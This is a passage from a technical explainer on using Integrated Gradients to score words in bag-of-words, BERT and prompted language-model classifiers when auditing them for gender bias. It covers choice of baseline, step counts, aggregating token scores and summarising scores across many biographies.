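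The argument doesn't apply to the surgeon classifier because it has only two outcomes. Its single logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, so the probability determines the logit. With more classes, an auditor can avoid the problem by explaining the difference between two logits, such as "surgeon" minus "physician", since anything added to both cancels out.

Scoring words on the difference between logits also avoids giving a positive score to a word that makes the class less likely. If "hospital" has a weight of +0.6 for surgeons and +1.5 for nurses, its score on the "surgeon" logit is positive, even though it makes "surgeon" less likely in a choice between the two occupations. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes this effect in image classifiers and says it is still debated whether to explain a single logit or the difference.

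For an audit, the logit (or a difference between logits) seems the better default, as long as the auditor discloses that choice. But few readers know what a shift of 0.8 in a logit means for an applicant, and they can't easily work it out from the weights. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) describes a study in which people predicted how a small logistic regression's probability would change when one input changed. They were much more accurate with a version of the model that replaced the sigmoid with straight-line segments. An auditor can avoid this difficulty by giving the probabilities before and after a swap next to the logit scores.

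### Words that are missing from the text

Against an empty baseline, "she" and nearly every other word in the vocabulary score zero in the "he" text. According to *Feature extraction*, a part of the documentation for the popular Python machine learning library scikit-learn, more than 99% of the values in a typical table of word counts are zero.

Whether a missing word can get a nonzero score depends on the baseline. SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression* compares each text with the average text, so a word's score is its weight times the difference between its value in the text and its average value. IG applied to the logit gives the same scores if its baseline is the average text. According to the documentation, a missing word such as "bad" is often as important in film reviews as the words that are present.

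Suppose half of the biographies contain one "she" and the other half one "he", so that the average baseline has a count of 0.5 for each pronoun. In the "he" text, "he" scores $0.4 \times 0.5 = +0.2$, and the missing "she" scores $-0.8 \times (-0.5) = +0.4$. Together the pronouns contribute +0.6, compared with +0.4 under the empty baseline. In the "she" text they contribute −0.6 instead of −0.8. The gap between the two texts is 1.2 with either baseline, but the classifier looks twice as sensitive to gender in women's biographies as in men's with the empty baseline, and equally sensitive in both with the average one. An auditor should therefore consider the baseline before reading much into a difference in size between the scores of "she" and "he".

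Some words are missing because many pipelines delete stop words, which are very common words that supposedly carry little information. An example in scikit-learn's documentation is "him". A classifier trained on the remaining text can't respond to the deleted pronouns, though it can still respond to proxy words. Scikit-learn's default tokeniser also splits words at apostrophes and drops single letters, so "women's" becomes "women". An audit of a CV classifier for "women's", the word that made Amazon's tool notorious, would then have to look for "women".

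### Words that share a weight

The weight of −0.8 for "she" depends partly on how the developer trained the classifier. "She", "her" and "women's" tend to occur in the same biographies, and when words always occur together, the training texts alone don't determine how to divide the weight among them.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a classifier from fitting accidents in its training data, usually determines how the weight is divided among the three words. The most common penalty is the sum of the squared weights. If the words need a total weight of −1.2, giving −0.4 to each produces a penalty of $3 \times 0.16 = 0.48$, while giving everything to "she" produces 1.44. The squared penalty therefore divides the weight equally. The lasso adds up absolute values, so its penalty is 1.2 for both arrangements and for everything in between, and the division depends on the training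 algorithm.

scikit-learn's *Linear Models* illustrates both outcomes in small regressions with two identical input columns. The squared penalty produces weights of 0.345 and 0.345, and one version of the lasso produces 0.6 and 0. When several features are correlated, according to the documentation, the lasso is likely to pick one of them at random. Without any penalty, least-squares regression becomes very sensitive to random errors in the data. Logistic regression in this library applies a penalty by default, so an auditor may be looking at its effects even if the developer never chose one.

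In a biography with one of each word, the three scores add up to −1.2 under both penalties. The largest single score is −0.4 with the squared penalty but may be −1.2 with the lasso. In a new biography that contains only "her", the score is −0.4 with the squared penalty and could be zero with the lasso. With the redundant pronouns discussed earlier, the classifier's output levelled off after the first one. Here every word adds its full weight, but training with the squared penalty spread the weight across the three words.

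The squared penalty also shrinks a signal less when many words express it, because splitting a total weight evenly across three interchangeable words cuts the penalty to a third. Many words express gender, so a classifier can rely on it heavily even when no single word has a large weight.

### From counts to tf-idf

Many bag-of-words classifiers replace raw counts with tf-idf values, which give rare words more influence. In scikit-learn's default version, the software multiplies each count by

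$$\log\frac{1+n}{1+\mathrm{df}} + 1$$

where $n$ is the number of texts in the collection and $\mathrm{df}$ the number that contain the word. It then divides all the values in a text by a common factor so that their squares sum to 1.

The IG score on the logit is still weight times value, but the value of a word now depends on the rest of the text. Suppose that in a large collection "she" occurs in half of the texts, "hospital" in 10% and "operates" in 2%. If the example contains no other words from the vocabulary, "she" has a value of 0.275. Adding "children", which occurs in 5% of the texts, reduces it to 0.231. The score of "she" shrinks by 16% even if "children" has a weight of zero.

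Deleting a word now also changes the tf-idf values of other words, so the classifier is not linear in the words a person would edit, although it is linear in the tf-idf values. If the weights are the same as before, "she" scores −0.220 in the original text, but deleting it raises the logit by 0.281 rather than 0.220 because the values of "operates" and "hospital" also rise.

### Adding a hidden layer

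A hidden layer lets a bag-of-words classifier respond to combinations of words, although it still ignores their order. Suppose the surgeon classifier gets one hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{she} + \text{hospital} - 1)$, and subtracts its value from the logit. In a text with at most one of each word, the unit is active only when both occur. The unit is inactive for the first half of the line from the empty text to "She operates at the hospital" and active for the second half, so it lowers the scores of both words by 0.5, "she" from −0.8 to −1.3 and "hospital" from +0.6 to +0.1. In a text without "hospital", "she" still scores −0.8.

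Weight times count no longer gives the IG scores, because "she" doesn't have a single weight. Deleting "she" from the text would raise the logit by 1.8, since the hidden unit would switch off entirely, but IG attributes only 1.3 of that change to "she". In general, there is no simple formula for the scores.

Potts (2022) ran IG on a classifier of this kind in a notebook for a Stanford course, using film reviews and an all-zero baseline. The classifier had labelled a neutral sentence as positive: "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the best." "Best" scored 0.43, and no other token scored above 0.05. "No" had no score because Potts had removed stop words beforehand. A reader can quickly find the source of the error from the scores, but someone who saw only the scores might not realise that the classifier never received the negation.

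### A reference for checking software

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, states, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Logistic regression is therefore a convenient test case for attribution methods. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) treats the terms of the log-odds as the correct answer and compares three explanation methods with them on 20 datasets. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) uses weight times value to check explanations written by language models. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) compares attribution scores with the weights by rank only, because the sigmoid means that the weights are not exact effects on the probability. For IG, the second closed form removes that limitation because it gives the exact score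 of every word.

This test is more useful for finding programming errors than for comparing IG with other methods. Unlike a completeness check, it can detect scores that have the right total but are assigned to the wrong words. Good results don't distinguish IG from LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) shows that LIME also recovers the coefficients of a logistic regression under certain conditions.

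If the test uses the logit, a program that evaluates the gradient at the wrong points still returns the right scores, because the gradient is the same everywhere. Using the probability instead can reveal the error. In the "she" text, for example, using only the gradient at the end of the line gives "she" a score of −0.171, while averaging over 20 evenly spaced points gives −0.192, which matches the exact answer to three decimals.

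The baseline in the test also matters. A toy implementation in Potts's notebook has a misplaced bracket, so it computes the intermediate points correctly only when the baseline is zero. Suppose a classifier has one word, a weight of 1 and no bias term, and the count goes from a baseline of 1 to 3. The program evaluates gradients between 2 and 4 instead of between 1 and 3. The logit score is still correct at 2, but the probability score is about 0.10 instead of $\sigma(3) - \sigma(1) = 0.22$, so only a test on the probability with a non-zero baseline exposes the mistake.

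## Computing token scores in a transformer classifier

A bag-of-words classifier represents each word by a single number, so IG produces one score per word. BERT represents each token by 768 numbers, and IG scores every one of them. To combine these scores into a single score for "she", an auditor has to make several choices that the IG formula doesn't specify. Some of these choices can change the score's size or rank, or remove its sign.

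### The procedure

Suppose a BERT classifier with one logit per occupation is given the sentence "She operates at the hospital", and an auditor wants to explain the logit for "surgeon". The software splits the text into tokens, adds a marker at each end and looks up the embeddings, giving a table $E$ with one row per token and 768 columns. The auditor builds a baseline table $B$ of the same size, for example by copying $E$ and setting every row to zero except those of the two markers.

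Next, the software creates $m$ intermediate tables, evenly spaced on the straight line from $B$ to $E$. In a table halfway along, every ordinary token has half its normal embedding. The software feeds each table to the classifier as if it came from a real text, and computes the gradient of the "surgeon" logit with respect to every number in the table. (A difference between two logits can be used instead, with the same advantages as in the bag-of-words classifier.) The software then multiplies the average gradient by $E - B$ to get a table of scores. It adds up each row to get one score per token, and adds up the scores of a split word's pieces to get one score per word.

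```
E = word_embeddings(tokens)              # n rows, 768 columns
B = copy of E, ordinary tokens replaced by the baseline vector
G = table of zeros, same size as E
for k = 1 to m:
    X = B + ((k - 0.5) / m) * (E - B)
    G = G + gradient of logit(X, "surgeon") with respect to X
S = (E - B) * (G / m)                    # number by number
token_score[i] = sum of row i of S
word_score[w]  = sum of token_score over the pieces of w
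gap = sum(token_score) - (logit(E, "surgeon") - logit(B, "surgeon"))
if gap is too large: increase m and repeat
```

The pseudocode computes each gradient at the midpoint of its interval, which usually takes fewer steps for the same accuracy than computing it at the end, as the 2017 formula does.

### How many steps

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps, which usually bring the sum of the scores to within about 5% of the true difference in output. They advise developers to check this and to increase $m$ if the gap is larger. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which was highly non-linear.

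Later measurements on text classifiers mostly fit this advice. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, ran IG on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The average gap was 8.1% with 10 steps, 3.4% with 30, 1.2% with 100 and 0.7% with 300. But the extra steps didn't make the scores better at finding the words that mattered. When Sanyal and Ren blanked out the top-scoring fifth of the words, the log-probability of the predicted class fell by about as much with 10 steps as with 300.

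*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) tried 50 to 1,000 steps on a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that rates how strongly a text expresses agency (the pursuit of goals). The gap levelled off at about 300 steps, but tests of whether the right words scored highly gave nearly the same results at every step count. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) used IG to help detect news texts that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. Word-ranking quality levelled off after 25 steps, but the detector kept improving up to 100.

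Fifty steps may be enough to find the highest-scoring words with a BERT-sized model, but an audit that compares the size of the score for "she" across texts needs more precision.

The final check in the pseudocode measures the accuracy of the calculation only for the text as a whole. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth functions, the gap is exactly the error of the numerical integration. But errors in individual scores can cancel. If the score for "she" is 0.3 too low and the score for "operates" is 0.3 too high, the gap is zero. It is safer to double $m$ as well and see whether the scores of the gender words change. A percentage limit on the gap also works badly when the text and the baseline have almost the same logit, because even a tiny error is then a large share of the difference. A fixed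 limit, such as 0.05 on the logit scale, avoids this.

### Zero, padding, mask or average

Four baselines are common for a token: the zero vector, the embedding of the padding token, the embedding of the mask token, and the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary. The padding token fills short texts up to a standard length. The mask token stands in for hidden words while BERT is trained to predict them.

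Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token as the baseline. The padding embedding is untrained, so it could lie close to some words and far from others. The mask token has replaced random words throughout training, so it should ideally be about as close to one word as to any other. Enguehard compared the two tokens using comprehensiveness, the average fall in the probability of the predicted class when the top-scoring 20% of the words are missing. Higher values are better. For DistilBERT on a standard set of film-review sentences, IG's comprehensiveness was 0.251 with the padding token and 0.445 with the mask token. It was also higher with the mask token in the other eight combinations of model and dataset.

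Aghababaei and colleagues found the opposite. The mask token did worst of the four baselines, by a small but consistent margin, and the other three were about equally good. The researchers chose zero because it brought the model's output for the baseline closest to zero. One of Enguehard's three models was also a RoBERTa, so the type of model can't fully explain the disagreement. The two studies also used different tasks and texts and may have treated the markers differently, and neither looked at gender words. Because the evidence is divided, an auditor should compute the scores with at least two baselines and report any conclusion about gender that depends on which baseline is used.

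The classifier may also treat the baseline as male or female. If most surgeons in the training data are men, it may treat a biography without pronouns much like a man's. "He" will then score close to zero and "she" strongly negative, even though swapping one for the other changes the logit by the same amount in either direction. The empty baseline produced similarly lopsided scores in the bag-of-words example. The mask token may be especially prone to this problem, since BERT has learned to predict masked words. Comparing the logit for the baseline with the logits for versions of the text with "he" and "she" helps to reveal it.

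If the auditor only cares about the difference between "she" and "he", the baseline can be the same text with the pronouns swapped. All other tokens then score zero, and the pronoun scores add up to the full effect of the swap. When the text has several pronouns, the scores show how IG divides that effect among them, but when it has only one, this is just a slow way to perform a counterfactual swap.

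### Markers and positions

BERT's classifier reads the final vector of the marker at the start of the text, so this marker can receive a large share of the total score if its embedding also changes between the baseline and the input. Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, noticed that ordinary IG gave the marker too much weight in a film-review classifier. The scores still add up to the difference in output, but part of that total belongs to a token that is identical in every text. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers fixed in their translation example, and Aghababaei and colleagues also fixed the padding. Fixed tokens score zero, so the words' scores account for the whole difference in output.

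A token's score can also include the effect of its position in the text. Before the first layer, BERT adds to each word embedding a vector for the token's position and another that distinguishes the first text from the second when the model reads a pair. It then applies layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each token's vector to a standard size. If the auditor interpolates only the word embeddings, the positions are the same in the baseline and the input, so the score for "she" reflects the choice of word. If the auditor instead interpolates the finished vectors towards zero, the score also includes the effect of "she" being the first word.

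Interpolating after the addition but before the layer normalisation gives badly wrong scores with a zero baseline. Layer normalisation maps a vector and half that vector to the same result, so the classifier's output is constant along almost the entire line and every token scores close to zero. The mistake shows up immediately in the completeness check, and no reasonable number of steps will fix it.

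### From 768 scores to one

The three usual ways to reduce a token's row of scores to one number are the sum, the mean and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squares. The choice can change which word appears to matter most. The table shows invented scores for a model whose embeddings have only four numbers.

| Token | Scores of the four numbers | Sum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
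| she | −0.5, +0.4, −0.4, +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.10 | 0.76 |
| operates | +0.2, +0.2, +0.1, +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.15 | 0.32 |
| hospital | +0.3, −0.3, +0.2, −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Total | | +0.2 | +0.05 | 1.59 |

According to the sums, "operates" matters most, "she" lowers the logit for "surgeon", and "hospital" has no net effect. Ranked by norm, "she" comes first and "hospital" is ahead of "operates". Norms are never negative, so they can't show whether a word raises or lowers the logit. They also lose completeness, since they add up to 1.59 although the logit rose by only 0.2 between the baseline and the text. Mersha and Kalita choose the sum for this reason. The mean keeps the sign and the order within a text, but it divides each sum by the length of the embedding, which makes scores hard to compare between models with different embedding lengths.

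Another weakness of the norm is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Suppose a token's embedding has two numbers, each 1 higher than in the baseline, with average gradients of 1 and −1. The scores are 1 and −1, so their sum is 0 and their norm is 1.41. If all the embeddings are rotated by 45 degrees and the network's first layer undoes the rotation, the classifier gives the same output for every text. But the differences from the baseline are now 1.41 and 0, and the gradients are 0 and −1.41. Both scores are therefore 0, which reduces the norm to 0 and leaves the sum unchanged.

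The norm may still be useful in a gender audit. One comparison found that norm-based scores tracked the effects of gender words better than mean-based ones, possibly because large positive and negative effects can cancel in a sum. "She" and "he" are both singular pronouns, so their embeddings probably have much in common. Swapping them changes only the parts that differ, and those parts may have large scores even if the row's sum is small. An auditor can easily compute both the norm and the sum, since they share the slow part of the calculation. The sum is the better default for any statement about direction or about shares of the output.

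### Word pieces and software

If a tokeniser splits "stewardess" into "steward" and "ess", with scores of +0.3 and −0.5, the word's score is their sum, −0.2. Adding the scores preserves completeness, while averaging them would make split words look less important than whole ones. But here the second piece marks the gender, and the sum hides most of its effect, so the separate scores are worth keeping for words on the gender list.

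Aghababaei and colleagues also add up the scores of each word's pieces, but before showing the results to readers, they set scores to zero if their sign disagrees with the overall output, merge words that belong together grammatically, and hide everything below the average. These steps make a coloured text easier to read, but they could remove evidence that an audit needs. For example, if a classifier labels a woman's biography "surgeon" despite a negative score for "she", that score is set to zero.

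Free software automates most of these steps. Aghababaei and colleagues used Captum, a library for PyTorch models. In *INTERPRETO*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) present a newer library and compare it with four others. They say only theirs lets the user choose between scores for tokens, words and sentences, so users of the other libraries have to combine token scores themselves. By default, it scores whole words and uses logits. They also write that attributions typically take 5 to 20 gradient computations, which is no more than the minimum that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended for IG. With any library, an auditor should set the number of steps and the baseline explicitly and report both.

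### Points that match no word

BERT represents the 30,000 tokens in its vocabulary as points in a 768-dimensional space, and nearly all of the space between them is empty. A point halfway between zero and the embedding of "she" is normally not the embedding of any token. Integrated Gradients moves all the embeddings in a text at the same time, so the classifier processes inputs made up entirely of such in-between points, which it never received in training. Its gradients there may be weak evidence of how it treats real sentences.

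Sanyal and Ren measured the problem by computing the average distance from each intermediate point to the nearest real embedding. For DistilBERT on the film-review sentences, the average was 0.344. Their method, Discretized IG, replaces the straight line with a path that stays closer to real words. It works backwards from the word to the baseline:

1. Find the 500 tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the current word.
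2. Choose one of them as the anchor. One version takes the token that needs the least adjustment in the next step. The other takes the token with the most coordinates already between the current word and the baseline.
3. Leave those coordinates alone. Move each of the others to a point slightly closer to the baseline than the current word is. The adjusted vector is the next point on the path.
4. Continue from the anchor until there are enough points, usually 30.
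5. At each point, multiply the gradient for every coordinate by the distance to the next point, and add up the results.

The adjustment in the third step ensures that no coordinate moves backwards. It also means that the points are near real words but not exactly on them. The average distance fell from 0.344 to about 0.23.

Sanyal and Ren tested their method with three models on three sets of film reviews and reported better results than IG and three other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. For DistilBERT on the review sentences, comprehensiveness rose from 0.248 to 0.310. People who saw highlighted sentences from two of the models also preferred the new method's explanations. This shows that the highlights looked convincing, but the classifier may have used other words.

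The gains probably do not come from staying near real words. Sanyal and Ren also tried picking each anchor at random from the whole vocabulary, and on long film reviews this achieved most of the improvement. The log-odds measure, on which lower is better, was −0.446 for IG, −0.834 with random anchors and −0.878 for the best version of the method. Shorter distances to real words also did not reliably go with better scores. The correlation between the two was almost perfect for DistilBERT on the review sentences, but it was −0.68 for RoBERTa on the long reviews, meaning that shorter distances went with worse results.

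Adding steps shrinks the completeness gap in IG, but in Discretized IG it also lengthens the path, and the gap grew from 2.3% with 10 points to 11% with 300. Placing extra points between neighbouring points on the path reduces the gap again. The search for anchors is also slow, because each anchor depends on the one before. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) instead starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and moves each towards a nearby word.

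### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard argues that even if every intermediate point were a real word, a sentence made of those words could mean something quite different from the original. Sequential IG therefore changes only one word at a time. To score "she", it replaces that token with the mask token and runs ordinary IG from the masked sentence to the original. It then restores "she" and repeats the process for "operates" and each remaining token. Finally, it rescales all the scores in the text by a common factor.

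The table gives Enguehard's comprehensiveness results on the film-review sentences, with the padding token and the mask token as the baseline.

| Method | DistilBERT, padding | DistilBERT, mask | RoBERTa, padding | RoBERTa, mask | BERT, padding | BERT, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.235 | 0.345 |
| Discretized IG | 0.310 | 0.384 | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.292 | 0.287 |
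| Sequential IG | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.440 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

With the padding token as the baseline, Discretized IG beats IG, as Sanyal and Ren had found. With the mask token, IG beats Discretized IG for all three models, on this dataset and the other two. Enguehard concludes that the gaps between real words probably matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought. Sequential IG has the highest values in the table and barely depends on the baseline.

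These results need a different interpretation, because Sequential IG is occlusion in disguise. Enguehard points out that the method is complete for each word separately. Before the rescaling, the score for "she" is therefore

$$F(\text{text}) - F(\text{text with "she" masked})$$

An auditor can compute this difference by running the classifier once more with "she" masked. Scoring every token in a 25-token sentence this way takes 26 runs and no gradients, while Sequential IG with 50 steps takes 1,250 gradient computations. The equivalence also helps explain the good results, because comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing words and so favours a method that ranks words by the effect of hiding them.

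It also means that Sequential IG shares occlusion's main weakness. If "she" and "her" give the classifier the same information, both can score zero. Biographies usually contain several pronouns, so this is a serious defect for a gender audit. The scores for a whole text don't add up to a meaningful total either. On BERT, the average gap between the total and the difference in output was 4.82, compared with 0.30 for IG.

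Sequential IG is slow on long texts. On Enguehard's hardware, scoring 2,000 long film reviews with BERT took about five days. Using only 10 steps per word reduces the time, and the results were still better than those of IG with the same computing time. When Aghababaei and colleagues tried Sequential IG on their agency model, it took about ten times as long as IG and did better only on comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens. They used a zero baseline, so this isn't an exact replication.

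### Avoiding steep gradients

A more recent method, Geodesic IG, chooses the path according to the classifier's gradients. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that a straight line can produce large scores simply because it runs along a steep region, such as the boundary between two classes. Geodesic IG therefore treats paths through steep regions as longer and looks for the shortest path. For inputs with only a few dimensions, it samples many points, links each to its neighbours, assigns each link a length based on the gradients along it, and finds the shortest chain of links from baseline to input. For inputs with more dimensions, it starts with the straight line and repeatedly adjusts the path to avoid steep regions without straying too far.

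Salek and Enguehard tested the method on an artificial dataset with two features and on 100 photographs, but not on text. On the photographs, the method scored 0.27 on a comprehensiveness measure, and IG scored 0.21. The method took about 14 minutes per image, and IG took about one second.

They motivate the method with a new axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute values of the scores to add up to the absolute change in output. This is possible only if no two scores have opposite signs. They present a theorem that a path method satisfies the axiom exactly when it follows a shortest path, where length is the total amount the output moves up and down along the path. The bag-of-words surgeon classifier is a counterexample. For "She operates at the hospital", every path gives the same scores of −0.8, +1.5 and +0.6. The straight line is a shortest path because the logit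 rises steadily along it, but the absolute scores add up to 2.9 and the logit changes by only 1.3.

The axiom is also a poor fit for an audit, because an auditor wants to know whether "she" lowers the score for "surgeon" while "operates" raises it, and a method that satisfied the axiom could never show both. Steering around steep regions may still help, but there is no evidence yet that it improves word scores.

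### Scores inside the layers

Three methods from 2026 apply IG to the vectors inside a transformer. Mersha and Kalita compute IG scores at every layer and combine them with the gradients of the attention weights. The words their method highlighted matched human annotators' choices better than the words IG highlighted. This is evidence that the scores look plausible, but combining and normalising them breaks the link to a difference in logits that completeness provides.

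In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) use IG to trace how tokens influence one another within a single layer of BERT. They take the distance a token's vector moves from its baseline as the output to explain, so their scores don't refer to any class. They found that the baseline for the attention step had the most effect on whether the parts of a layer added up to the whole, which suggests that applying IG inside the network still requires choosing a baseline.

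*IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) divides the probability of a language model's predicted word among the model's layers. The contributions add up exactly with any number of integration steps, because each is the difference between the probabilities that the model's output step computes from one layer and from the next. They leave out a layer's effect on later layers. The method can show how late in the network a prediction appears, but not which words of the text produced it.

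### Language models that classify through a prompt

Many developers now classify texts by giving a language model an instruction, such as "Name the occupation of the person in this biography", followed by the text. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary to choose the next token of its answer, and has no separate logit for a class such as "surgeon". Computing gradients requires access to the model's weights, so an auditor can't use IG on models that a company offers only as a service.

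The auditor first chooses which output to explain. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) explain the log-probability of one token given everything before it. For a classifier, the log-probability of "surgeon" minus that of "physician" is usually more informative. It equals the difference between the two logits, so it isn't affected by the many tokens that are not valid answers. If a label has several tokens, the auditor can add up their log-probabilities, each computed given the label's earlier tokens. By linearity, the IG scores add up in the same way. Poché and colleagues recommend generating the answer first and passing it to the software as the text to explain.

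It is better to keep the instruction fixed, like BERT's markers, along with any list of possible answers and the formatting around the user's message. If the instruction's tokens also started at the baseline, the input at the start of the line would contain no question, and much of the credit would go to words like "occupation". Keeping them fixed gives all the credit to the biography. The scores then depend on the instruction's wording, so the auditor should repeat the calculation with a few others. Any gender words in the instruction, such as "his or her occupation", also get a score of zero, even if they influence the answer. Deleting them is a simple way to test for that influence.

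Many of these models have no mask token, so Enguehard suggests using the padding token instead. These models also need more steps than BERT. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared settings from 100 to 1,500 steps and chose 500 for models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families and 1,000 for Qwen. *XU-RS* (2026) measured a prompt against 128 reference inputs, using 512 steps for most and 2,048 for five, which took 73,216 gradient evaluations in total.

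With a zero baseline, a coarse grid of points can miss a lot of the change in the model's output. This may be partly because models of this kind rescale each token's vector before the first attention operation. Attention then gives much the same result for a small fraction of an embedding as for the whole, so a lot of the change happens in a short stretch next to the baseline.

There is some evidence that IG works poorly in this setting. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 test texts by joining a passage from a story to a science passage that answers a question. They took the share of credit given to the relevant words of the science passage and subtracted the share given to the story. IG scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four language models, so it gave more credit to the irrelevant story than to the relevant words. Their own method scored up to 5.10. A difference between two shares can't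 exceed 1, so the published figures don't match the definition of the measure, and the size of the advantage is hard to judge. Their method also produces no negative scores, so it couldn't show that "she" counts against "surgeon".

If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning contains "She trained as a nurse", the answer may depend more on that sentence than on the biography. IG applied to the final answer, with the reasoning held fixed, misses any influence that "she" in the biography had on the reasoning. The word can therefore score near zero even when the model relies strongly on gender. To include the influence through the reasoning, the auditor would have to swap the pronouns in the biography and let the model write its reasoning again.

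## Summarising scores over many texts and comparing them between tasks

IG scores each occurrence of "she" separately. An audit of 10,000 biographies can produce tens of thousands of pronoun scores, which the auditor has to turn into a statement about the classifier. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) explains that this is hard because each score applies to a single decision, and a large collection of scores also contains noise and irrelevant occurrences. The choice of summary also matters, because pronoun scores of +0.3, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.2 average to zero although none of them is zero.

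### Averages for a single word

Suppose a word occurs $N$ times in the test texts, with scores $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The usual summaries are the mean, the mean absolute score and the standard deviation:

$$\bar a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \overline{\lvert a\rvert} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lvert a_i\rvert, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

The median is the middle score once the scores are in order. The table applies all four to invented scores on the "surgeon" logit.

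| Word | Scores | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Mean absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| her | +0.3, −0.3, +0.2, −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| the | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| she | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| waitress | 0, 0, 0, −1.0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The mean score is the same for "she", which has a small negative score in every text, and "waitress", which has a large negative score in only one. The median doesn't distinguish "waitress" from "the", because it isn't affected by that one large score. The mean absolute score is the same for "her", "she" and "waitress", so it doesn't show whether a word raises the logit, lowers it or does both. The standard deviation doesn't distinguish "she" from "the", because it is zero for both.

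No single statistic is enough to summarise a phrase's scores over many texts. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (2023), which applies IG to online advertisements, reports the mean, standard deviation and number of occurrences for every phrase. Its example phrase has scores of 0.1, −0.8 and 1.2, which vary so widely (standard deviation 0.82) that their mean of 0.2 is not very informative alone. However, an auditor should not copy the study's method for scoring tokens. It divides the sum of a token's embedding scores by their L2 norm, which removes their size. A token with embedding scores of 0.001 and 0.001 therefore gets the same score, 1.41, as a token with embedding scores of 1 and 1.

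Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, give a real example of scores cancelling out. They trained BERT models to detect dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture, and averaged the IG scores of 163 words. Across these words, the average of the signed means was −0.0015 and the average of the mean absolute scores was 0.0724. A word's signed mean $\bar a$ and mean absolute score $\overline{\lvert a\rvert}$ together show how far its scores conflict, because positive scores make up a share of $(1 + \bar a/\overline{\lvert a\rvert})/2$ of its total absolute score. "Cookies" had a signed mean of +0.113 and a mean absolute score of 0.298, so about 69% of its total was positive and 31% negative. "Lid" had means of −0.140 and 0.146, so 98% of its total was negative.

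A mean absolute score above zero is not by itself evidence of reliance, because random errors around a true score of zero also make the mean absolute score positive. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this mean is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. In the dementia study, all 163 words had mean absolute scores of at least 0.018.

Scores can cancel out when averaged if the software explains whichever class the model predicts. A word that favours "nurse" over "surgeon" then gets positive scores in texts labelled "nurse" and negative scores in texts labelled "surgeon". The auditor can avoid this by explaining the same output for every text and averaging separately for each class. Wang and colleagues similarly analysed each combination of predicted class and social group separately. Narrower groups can also help. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection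 in Dialogues* (2025) grouped explanations by dialogue act, the function of an utterance in a conversation, and the resulting word lists fitted individual predictions better than one global list in every setting tested. For biographies, the natural grouping is by occupation.

### Summaries for a whole text

A text often contains several gender words. If $G$ is the set of gender-word tokens in a text of $n$ tokens, Wang and colleagues' gender-word reliance score is the score with the largest absolute value, with its sign:

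$$R = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \underset{j \in G}{\arg\max}\ \lvert a_j\rvert$$

They also tried the sum and the average of the gender words' scores and got similar results. This may not hold for biographies, where the attribution can be spread over many pronouns, leaving $R$ small. Noise also tends to make $R$ larger in texts with more gender words. If the scores are only independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the median size of $R$ is $0.67\sigma$ with one gender word and $1.83\sigma$ with ten. An auditor who uses $R$ should compare texts with similar numbers of gender words, or report the sum as well.

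Another option is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on gender words:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} \lvert a_j\rvert}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert a_i\rvert}$$

Experiments in which researchers know the important words in advance use a similar quantity, called mass accuracy. In "She operates at the hospital", where "she" has a logit score of −0.8 and two other words score +1.5 and +0.6, the share of "she" is 0.8/2.9, or 28%. In a longer biography where "she" has the same score but the surgical terms total +6.8, its share is 11%, even though replacing "she" with "he" raises the logit by 1.2 in both texts. The share also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word raises or lowers the logit, and hundreds of tiny scores in a long text can make it small.

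The rank of a gender word is one plus the number of tokens with a larger absolute score:

$$r_j = 1 + \#\{i : \lvert a_i\rvert > \lvert a_j\rvert\}$$

"She" ranks second in the short sentence. Ranks are easy to understand and robust against a few extreme scores, but they don't show how large the scores are, so some word ranks first even in a text where every score is close to zero.

### How many texts lie behind an average

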